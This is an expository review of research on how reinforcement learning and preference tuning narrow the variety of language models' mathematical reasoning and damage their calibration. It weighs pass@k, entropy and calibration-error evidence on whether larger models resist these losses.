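Most mathematics problems have one right answer and several ways to reach it. A model can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² by induction, or by writing each odd number as a difference of two squares so that almost all the terms in the sum cancel. A model that always uses induction will fail on problems that need another method.

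Tuned models also try fewer ways of solving a problem than base models, and there is little evidence that increasing model size corrects this. The cleanest comparison across sizes covers Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B. At every size, the base model overtook its reinforcement-trained version in problems solved when both could make enough attempts. A later study found the same pattern in two 1.5B models but not in two 7B models, which is the best sign so far that size might help.

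### Fresh starts and changes of mind

A model can vary its approach across separate attempts, using induction in one and cancellation in the next. It can also change approach within a single attempt. Reasoning models sometimes abandon an approach partway through the reasoning they write before answering, often after the word "Wait".

The variety across attempts doesn't show how many methods each attempt tries. Ten attempts that all start with induction and then switch to cancellation look less varied than ten split evenly between the two methods, even if each attempt in the split group sticks with its first idea.

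*Know Thy Reasoner* works out when switching within a chain pays. Suppose a model has time for two tries. Let πᵢ be the probability that it starts with approach i, θᵢ the success rate of that approach, θ̄₋ᵢ the average success rate of the other approaches, and ρ the chance of switching after a failure. Compared with repeating the first approach, switching changes the chance of success by

ρ × Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ).

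Suppose a model starts with induction 80 per cent of the time and with cancellation the other 20 per cent. Induction succeeds on 20 per cent of tries and cancellation on 60 per cent. The model's chance of solving the problem within two tries is 46 per cent if it repeats its first approach after a failure and 68 per cent if it switches. But if it started with cancellation 80 per cent of the time, switching would lower its chance from 74 to 68 per cent.

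The study did not test this part of the theory on real models. A "Wait" may introduce a new approach or just more of the old one, and someone would have to read each chain of reasoning to tell. The evidence on size therefore comes almost entirely from separate attempts at a problem. When researchers suppressed Olmo 3's written reasoning, its final answers to mathematics problems stayed just as similar, so the written reasoning is not what makes its attempts alike.

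### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. On a test with two problems, one model might solve each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second.

| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each problem half the time | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Always solves one, never the other | 50% | 50% | 50% |

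These models would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but extra attempts help the first model and not the second. With ten attempts, the first model's chance of failing a given problem is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, because all ten would have to go wrong.

Researchers usually draw more attempts than k and average over every possible choice of k among them. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is

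1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct attempts out of ten, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent.

A model can achieve a high pass@k with a single method. The first model in the table might use induction every time and make an arithmetic error in half its attempts. Pass@k therefore measures how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, which only partly depends on how many approaches it tries. It also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. Majority voting, which helped a small Qwen model on mathematics, works only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if the right answer appears once.

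### How far apart the attempts are

*Know Thy Reasoner* measures variety more directly. The researchers took problems from the hardest level of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and collected up to 32 attempts at each from every model. They turned each attempt into an embedding and computed the root-mean-square distance of the embeddings from their centre.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Share retained | Base, correct attempts only |
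|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.35 | 0.24 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 0.56 | 0.32 | 57% | 0.41 |

The largest tuned model's attempts are slightly more varied than those of the other two, but it also lost the most variety in tuning. Both results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because each model comes from a different family.

Much of Nemotron's large loss of variety came from wrong attempts, which were more spread out than correct ones in the base models. In the tuned Qwen and Olmo models, wrong and correct attempts were spread out almost equally, so the overall distances are a fair estimate of the distances between correct attempts. Counting only correct attempts, Qwen kept about 80 per cent of its variety and Olmo about 83 per cent. If the tuned Nemotron model's wrong and correct attempts were also spread out almost equally,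 it kept about 78 per cent, close to the other two families.

The study also included versions of Qwen and Olmo trained with RLVR. Qwen's RLVR version gave more varied responses than its ordinary instruction-tuned version, while Olmo's gave responses that were about as varied or slightly less so. Embeddings also reflect layout and wording, so these distances don't directly measure how many approaches a model tried.

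### New attempts or repairs

The variety of a model's attempts affects how best to spend a fixed number of them. *Know Thy Reasoner* compared 16 fresh attempts at each of 1,024 problems with two ways of repairing failed attempts, using the same token budget. Both repair methods generated 32 short openings, kept the six that looked most different, and spent the rest of the budget improving what followed from them. One method, branching, went back to points where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and continued differently. In the other, the model wrote a critique of its failed attempt and tried again. The figures are the share of problems solved at least once.

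| Model | Fresh attempts | Branching | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, RLVR | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 68% | 82% | 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR | 72% | 83% | 78% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 93% | 77% | 83% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, tuned | 50% | 64% | 69% |

Repair helped every tuned model, though it helped Qwen's instruct version only slightly, and repair badly hurt two of the three base models. The paper's explanation is that a base model's fresh attempts keep finding new approaches, so limiting it to six openings misses many of them. A tuned model's fresh attempts mostly repeat the same approach, so it loses little from having fewer openings and gains from carrying out that approach more carefully.

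The Qwen figures fit this account. If every problem were equally hard, a model that solves 90 per cent of them in 16 attempts would solve 58 per cent in six. Because real problems vary in difficulty, the six-attempt figure would be higher. The base model scored 64 per cent with six openings plus repairs, so the repairs seem to have added very little.

Olmo's base model is an exception, because it improved with both methods. Some of the tuned models' gains may also come from lower starting scores, which left more room to improve. The four that solved 72 per cent or less with fresh attempts gained the most, while Qwen's instruct model, at 91 per cent, had little left to gain. That can't explain why Qwen's base model fell by 26 points when the instruct model, which started at nearly the same score, did not fall.

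Nemotron shows the biggest contrast between a base model and its tuned version, but this is weak evidence about size. The tuned model often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which lowered its score for fresh attempts and exaggerated its gain from repair. The researchers list size among the factors that could confound their results.

They also tried branching during reinforcement learning, with Qwen3 1.7B. The base model's best accuracy was 16 per cent with branching and 27 per cent with ordinary attempts. The tuned model's was 59 per cent with branching and 61 per cent with ordinary attempts. These results are in the same direction as the earlier ones, though the researchers had not adjusted the branching settings for training.

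### When base models overtake

RLVR makes a model much more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RLVR versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem to test whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier project had trained the RLVR versions directly from these base models with GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same problem. The project rewarded only correct answers and used the same two mathematics datasets for every model.

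With few attempts per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models at every size. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Another 32B model, trained with an algorithm called DAPO, started almost 30 per cent ahead of its base model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the base model still overtook it. Increasing model size from 7B to 32B therefore did not fully restore the coverage that training removed.

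Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tracked it over time. This table gives the percentage it solved of 821 held-out competition problems and of MATH500, an easier test.

| Training steps | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
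| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, the score on the competition problems rose 3.2 points at one attempt and fell 4.4 points at 256. At 256 attempts, the model trained for 150 steps was still ahead of the base model on MATH500, and a model trained with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, was ahead by 0.5 or 0.6 points on all three problem sets tested. The paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore a little too strong. Training length matters here, as it did in RLHF, so a comparison between model sizes needs to control for it.

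Raising the trained 7B model's temperature until its next-token entropy matched the base model's improved its results slightly, but it still fell short of the base model at large k. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left accuracy at one attempt about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion to drop the penalty, which their own results could not establish.

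### Lucky answers

A model that makes a thousand attempts may get a right answer by luck, which would inflate base models' scores most at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

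These checks seem to have been lenient. In one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model had to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It set up the right equation but added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled, giving the correct answer of 73. The model found a valid approach, but its answer was partly luck. This is less of a problem for programming, where a program that passes every test is seldom a guess, and the base and trained models showed the same reversal there.

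The models solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On the AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, and failed on four that its starting model had solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, similar to its own more typical attempts, though this check used only two problems.

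*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that points to the same conclusion. It identifies 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after it. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. But it solved them on about a quarter of single attempts, so they were not at the limit of its ability.

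### Whether more training extends a model's reach

Other researchers argue that RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems if it runs for long enough or on suitable tasks. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training finds strategies that base models do not reach even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the clearest gains in *ProRL* came on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles that involve arranging letters on a grid.

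*RL Grokking Recipe* trained a model in stages on a single family of artificial puzzles, because a model trained on a large mixture of problems may have picked up a method from any of them. The model went on to solve the whole family. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also used controlled problems, at five levels of difficulty. The pretrained model almost never solved the hardest ones, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. Training the model to imitate its own successes produced faster gains at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving the model.

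A base model that fails to solve a problem in 1,024 attempts may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 1,024 about 90 per cent of the time. Every model gives some probability to every string of text, so a "new" solution can only mean one that was too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, these studies do show that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. They are compatible with the results on ordinary mathematics, where pretraining has already covered many of the useful methods and later training mostly changes how often the model uses them.

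### A reversal at 1.5B but not at 7B

Pass@k curves can cross by chance, especially when they lie close together at large k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests for this by comparing models on the same problems and calculating a margin of error for the whole curve. On 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5B models fell behind their starting models at large k, but two 7B models did not.

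One of the 7B models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts up to 128, and its lead was statistically clear up to 33 attempts. The other, Skywork-OR1-7B, led its starting model by 3.7 points at one attempt and was level with it at 128. In the 1.5B pairs, the starting models ran out of tokens on 7.8 per cent of attempts, compared with at most 0.7 per cent for the trained models, which should have made it harder for the starting models to move ahead.

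This would be expected if larger models resisted the loss of coverage, but four models from different training projects cannot show that size was the reason. The study attributes the reversals to particular models and training regimes. Its "base" models also differ from Yue and colleagues'. AceReason, for instance, started from a Qwen model that had been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and Yue and colleagues found that such distillation raises pass@k well above the original base model's. Such a starting model is already tuned in the sense used here, so the comparison does not measure any variety lost at that earlier stage.

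Even setting those problems aside, the 1.5B and 7B results would not support a simple rule that larger models keep their coverage. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake tuned ones at 7B, 14B and 32B, so the training recipe must matter too.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

The most detailed evidence about size comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They applied RLVR to 11 base models with 0.5B to 32B parameters and recorded the average entropy of their next-token probabilities. Entropy fell close to zero in every run that had no measures to prevent this. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

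Accuracy and entropy followed a simple curve,

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model and dataset. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 16 per cent at an entropy of 1, 37 per cent at 0.5, and 50 per cent at zero. When no entropy remains, accuracy can rise no further, so b − a is the model's ceiling. For Qwen2.5, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average.

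Within the Qwen2.5 family, the coefficients a and b each changed by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. Cui and colleagues say this would let developers predict a large model's final accuracy from smaller ones. They expected larger models to gain more accuracy for the entropy they lose and to reach a higher maximum.

The coefficients describe how much accuracy a model gains as its entropy falls. Entropy fell in the larger models too, so these results don't show that increasing model size restores diverse reasoning. A 32B model may finish with much higher accuracy than a 0.5B model, but its next-token entropy may be just as low.

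The paper's explanation for falling entropy suggests that increasing model size could even worsen the loss of diversity. Entropy drops when the choices a model is already likely to make also earn above-average rewards, and it can rise when a rare choice earns a high reward. This link between probability and reward was stronger on easier problems. The same training problems are easier for a larger model, so its range of methods may narrow faster on them. Rare methods also get few chances to earn a reward. If a model uses a method in one of every hundred attempts and training draws eight attempts per problem, the method appears in only about 8 per cent of those sets of eight.

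### Keeping entropy up

Cui and colleagues then limited the updates on the small fraction of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy. Their better method, KL-Cov, raised average accuracy over seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent at 7B, and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent at 32B. On the 2024 AIME, the gain was 1.4 points at 7B and 15.0 at 32B. They infer that the larger model had learned more useful things in pretraining and could use them once it was free to explore.

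That is a reasonable guess, but there are only two sizes, and the researchers applied the penalty to ten times as large a share of tokens at 7B as at 32B. The AIME has 30 problems, so 15 points is about four or five problems. We also can't tell from accuracy whether the 32B model used more methods or just found better ones. In their experiments, the researchers saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

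*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at 3B and 7B, and their ranking changed with both model size and the measure used. Clip-Cov, the other method from Cui and colleagues, had the best average accuracy at 3B, and KL-Cov had the best at 7B. At 7B, DAPO solved the most MATH500 problems when the model always chose its most likely token (77.2 per cent), but KL-Cov solved more when given 64 attempts per problem (94.0 against 92.6 per cent). GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still reached 71.0 per cent on MATH500 at 7B. Clip-Cov's accuracy at 7B fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps late in training, as the model began writing until it reached the token limit.

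The entropy curve also depends on settings unrelated to model size. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied the limits that training algorithms place on how far one update can change a token's probability. Adjusting those limits alone prevented the collapse in entropy and improved pass@k. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that, with an entropy bonus in place, entropy fell steadily on one training dataset and rose steadily on another.

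## Does size repair the calibration that tuning damages?

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence suggests. Base models usually come close to this, and tuning usually makes them overconfident. In a comparison of two sizes in each of three families, the larger tuned models had smaller calibration errors and lost less calibration in tuning. But they were about as confident as the smaller models, and their calibration errors were smaller mainly because they got more answers right. When the models had to state their confidence as a percentage, tuning damaged the larger model's calibration more in two of the three families.

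### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, that bin has an error of 0.2. The ECE is the average over all bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

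ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and 60 are right, its ECE is 0.1.

A low ECE does not mean that a model's confidence is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent, nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to check. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this. The model that always reports 70 per cent would score 0.21, while one that reported 95 per cent for its right answers and 5 per cent for its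 wrong ones would score 0.0025.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can take the probability of each letter's token on a multiple-choice question. For an open question, they can sample many answers and take the share that agree with the most common one, although this is a poor measure when tuning has made all the samples alike. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high", which is the only kind of confidence ordinary users see. A model may be well calibrated by one of these methods and badly calibrated by another.

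### Calibrated but repetitive

A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is perfectly calibrated on that question, even though its answers never vary. A request for a joke has no right answer, so calibration does not apply.

Calibration requires variety when a question has a right answer but the model can't determine it with certainty. Suppose the first of two plausible answers is right for 60 per cent of a set of similar questions. A calibrated model's samples should split 60–40 between the two answers. If tuning makes the model give the first answer every time, it loses both variety and calibration. A larger model is uncertain less often because it has learned more of the answers, so it can become less varied on factual questions while staying well calibrated.

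### Why pretraining should produce calibration

A pretrained model's confidence in the meaning of a whole answer can be accurate, even though pretraining only teaches the model to predict the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by asking how a small correction would improve a miscalibrated model.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. In the 60–40 case, the average loss is 0.67 if the model gives the first answer a probability of 60 per cent, 0.70 at 70 per cent, and 1.85 at 99 per cent. An overconfident model could therefore lower its loss by making every wording of its top answer slightly less likely.

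Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with partial support from earlier theory, that pretraining finds any such correction that is easy to learn. The model has to start applying the correction at the first token, so the correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide between meanings. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that it solves by writing out its reasoning, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written.

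To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B, to predict the model's final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted badly. Both happened whenever the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the 0.5B model answered in full sentences. A very small model may therefore be worse calibrated for some kinds of answer, but the theory has no term for size.

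### Why preference training need not

Preference optimisation and RLVR maximise a reward, so the argument about training loss no longer applies. In the 60–40 case, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first answer has an average reward of 0.6 and the second 0.4. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the RLHF target multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. The model's probability of giving that answer rises from 60 to 99 per cent, but the answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time. This happens even though the reward contains no mistakes, and a larger model trained to the same target would be just as overconfident.

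Reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, according to a finding by Leng and colleagues (2025) cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). As with familiar wording, even a small bonus could make confident wording much more common, whatever the size of the language model.

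SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the theory allows calibration to survive it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with two Zephyr models made from it. The model trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one trained with SFT alone were better calibrated. Liu also found that next-token entropy in the Zephyr series fell more during DPO than during SFT. But all three models have 7B parameters, so comparing them can show which stage damages calibration but not whether size limits the damage.

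### Base and tuned models from 0.5B to 72B

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5B to 72B parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, write out its reasoning before answering.

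The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used software to group them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than 1B parameters. Many of the tuned models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

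Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident in mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence is only 60 per cent. If this happens on most problems, accuracy will be far higher than confidence. This calibration error comes from too much variety, so tuning can reduce it by making the answers more alike.

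The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for model size because developers often do not publish training details. Accuracy also reflects the quality of the training data, so this is only a rough test. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy among base models that answered directly. Among the overconfident models, the two were hardly related, except that accuracy limits how large the error can be.

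The ceiling exists because an overconfident model cannot be more than 100 per cent confident. If a small model always reports 100 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time, its calibration error is 0.4. If a larger model also always reports 100 per cent but is right 80 per cent of the time, its error is 0.2, half as large. Yet the larger model's confidence is no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

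The appendix gives errors for individual models, including these Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct:

| Qwen3 model | Phrase, base | Phrase, tuned | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Reasoning, base | Reasoning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.941 | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.951 | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

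When the models answer in a sentence, the calibration gap between base and tuned models is 0.47 at 4B and 0.48 at both 8B and 14B, so there is no sign that size restores calibration. When they write out their reasoning, the tuned models are better calibrated than their base models at all three sizes, but this advantage shrinks from 0.13 at 4B to 0.05 at 14B.

For answers in a phrase, an error of 0.94 means the model was almost completely confident but right at most about 6 per cent of the time. These errors should be interpreted with caution because Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded those responses, and the few that remained may not be typical.

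The tuned 32B model had errors of 0.92, 0.34 and 0.08 in the three styles. Ranked from largest to smallest, each is lower than the corresponding error of the 14B model, which could be a small benefit of scale or a result of higher accuracy. The 32B base model is not public, so the gap between base and tuned models at that size is unknown. Mistral's models showed the opposite pattern. On the same problems, the tuned Ministral 8B had errors of 0.02 to 0.14, while the much larger Mistral Large, released at about the same time, had errors of 0.19 to 0.31.

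### Earlier results on multiple choice

Two earlier studies found that larger base models are better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. It got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

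*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia base models from 70M to 12B parameters. Size made little difference to calibration when the models predicted ordinary text, and all had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. Size helped more when they predicted the first token of a name in a factual passage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, even the largest models did little better than chance, but calibration error fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident in their guesses.

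These findings differ from those of Nakkiran and colleagues partly because the tests differ. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to match an answer to its letter, and small base models may be bad at this even when their confidence in freely written answers is well calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after RLHF. The models looked miscalibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. If a tuned model gives one of two options a probability of 95 per cent, for example, a temperature of 2.5 lowers this to about 76 per cent. The model still ranks the same option first, so its accuracy doesn't change.

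This works because the whole answer to a multiple-choice question is one token. The result does not show that changing the temperature would restore variety to stories or advice, where high temperatures soon produce gibberish.

Zhu and colleagues then tuned one model, LLaMA-7B, in several ways. SFT generally damaged its calibration, and the damage grew with each pass through the data. Tuning on Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, did more harm than tuning on an equal number of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the volunteers' examples were more varied. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did less harm than training the whole model. Further training with RLHF did not make calibration noticeably worse.

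In the Zephyr comparison, SFT did little harm and DPO did a lot, which seems to contradict this result. However, the theory predicts calibration only on text like the training data, and three passes through a small, repetitive dataset can make a model worse at predicting other text. The RLHF stage also started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, and it used LoRA, so it could do less further damage. As with variety, which stage does the most harm depends on the data and on what earlier stages have already done to the model.

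### Two sizes in three families

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether size limits the damage. They compared base and tuned versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU questions. The values in the table's last column are estimates, calculated by adding each tuned model's calibration error to its accuracy. This assumes the model was overconfident throughout.

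| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, tuned | Average confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 69% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 73% | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 74% | 99% |

The calibration gap between base and tuned models shrinks with size, from 0.10 to 0.05 in Llama, from 0.20 to 0.10 in Qwen3 and from 0.36 to 0.14 in Gemma 3. Taken at face value, these figures show that size restores some of the calibration lost in tuning in all three families. In practice, someone who trusts the larger model's confidence will be wrong less often.

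But the tuned models' confidence barely changes with size, and in Llama it rises slightly. A base model's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the Gemma 3 base models' confidence must have risen as their accuracy rose from 49 per cent at 4B to 73 per cent at 27B. The tuned Gemma 3 models were almost completely confident at both sizes. Their confidence was more justified at the larger size, but it was no more sensitive to whether an answer was right.

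These estimates depend on how the researchers calculated ECE. The researchers say they used the probabilities of all four options, but the reported errors look too large for that. A model that put all its probability on one option and was right 58 per cent of the time would have an error of about 0.21 over all four options, half the error reported for the tuned Gemma 3 4B. The reported errors fit a calculation based on each model's top answer.

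The sample also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the paper's 18 reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the researchers used 285 questions, or five per subject. Chance could then shift an accuracy by two or three percentage points and account for much of the base models' small errors. The change in Gemma 3 is too large to be noise, but the change in Llama is less certain.

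The researchers also tested the tuned models without the chat template, to find out how much of the damage came from the format. On average, tuning raised ECE by 0.131, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027, about a sixth of the total. The template's share was higher in the larger model of each family: 57 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B against 49 per cent for the 8B model, 24 against 1 per cent in Qwen3, and 16 against 11 per cent in Gemma 3. So in comparisons between a base model without a template and a tuned model with one, the format may account for more of the gap at larger sizes.

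### Confidence in words

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models to state their confidence, as a percentage, that it was correct.

| Model | ECE of stated percentage, base | ECE of stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.676 |
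| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The gap between base and tuned models grows with size in Llama (from 0.17 to 0.24) and Qwen3 (from 0.20 to 0.27), but shrinks in Gemma 3 (from 0.26 to 0.16). The same pattern appears when the models choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and when the researchers ask whether the answer is correct and read the probability of the word "true". The wording of one question is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. However, three families are too few to establish a general rule.

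Base models were also badly calibrated when measured this way, and tuning made them worse. Pretraining does little to train a model to attach accurate percentages to its own answers, and the theory about meanings does not cover these percentages.

The calibration errors are large partly because three of every four answers in this test were wrong. A model that always reported 90 per cent confidence would have an ECE of 0.65. The test shows how readily models endorse wrong answers, but it probably exaggerates the error users would see, because in ordinary use a model judges an answer it chose itself, which is right more often.

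Tuned models were more confident in an answer when the template marked it as their own. Moving the same answer into the user's message lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. Size had no consistent effect on this bias, which was weaker in the larger Llama model but stronger in the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. GPT-5.2, a closed model, also showed the bias.

Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. The text in their set-up did not mark which words were the model's own, so the bias probably arose because the model was asked about answers it was already likely to give. A chat template explicitly labels the model's words, which may strengthen the bias.

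Developers could settle some of these questions, because they have the base versions of their largest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how RLHF affected calibration, but reports on later releases did not.

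### Too random or too predictable

Calibration can also be measured on stories and other long texts, which have no right answers to count. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare the entropy of the text a model generates with its log loss on human text, which is higher when the model assigns that text a lower probability. The model is calibrated in this sense if the two are equal. Its text is too random if the entropy is higher than the log loss, and too predictable if it is lower.

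Most of Cao and colleagues' results concern base models. They tested four model families, from 410M to 72B parameters, on continuing Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. The models' text became more random as it grew longer, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that a model occasionally produces a rare token that appeared only about once in its training data. That token becomes part of the text the model must continue, which makes its later predictions worse.

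More training data should help only slowly, because a larger dataset also contains new rare items. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing an item seen only once in m training examples is roughly proportional to m^(1/α − 1). The researchers measured α at about 1 for the articles and stories, so the exponent is close to zero, and at 1.5 for the programs, so the exponent is about −0.33.

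The measured errors followed a similar pattern. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, error scaled with model size to the power of about −0.13 for articles and stories and −0.35 for programs. A tenfold increase in parameters would therefore cut the error by about 26 per cent in prose and 55 per cent in code. In the older families, size made almost no difference to the error in prose.

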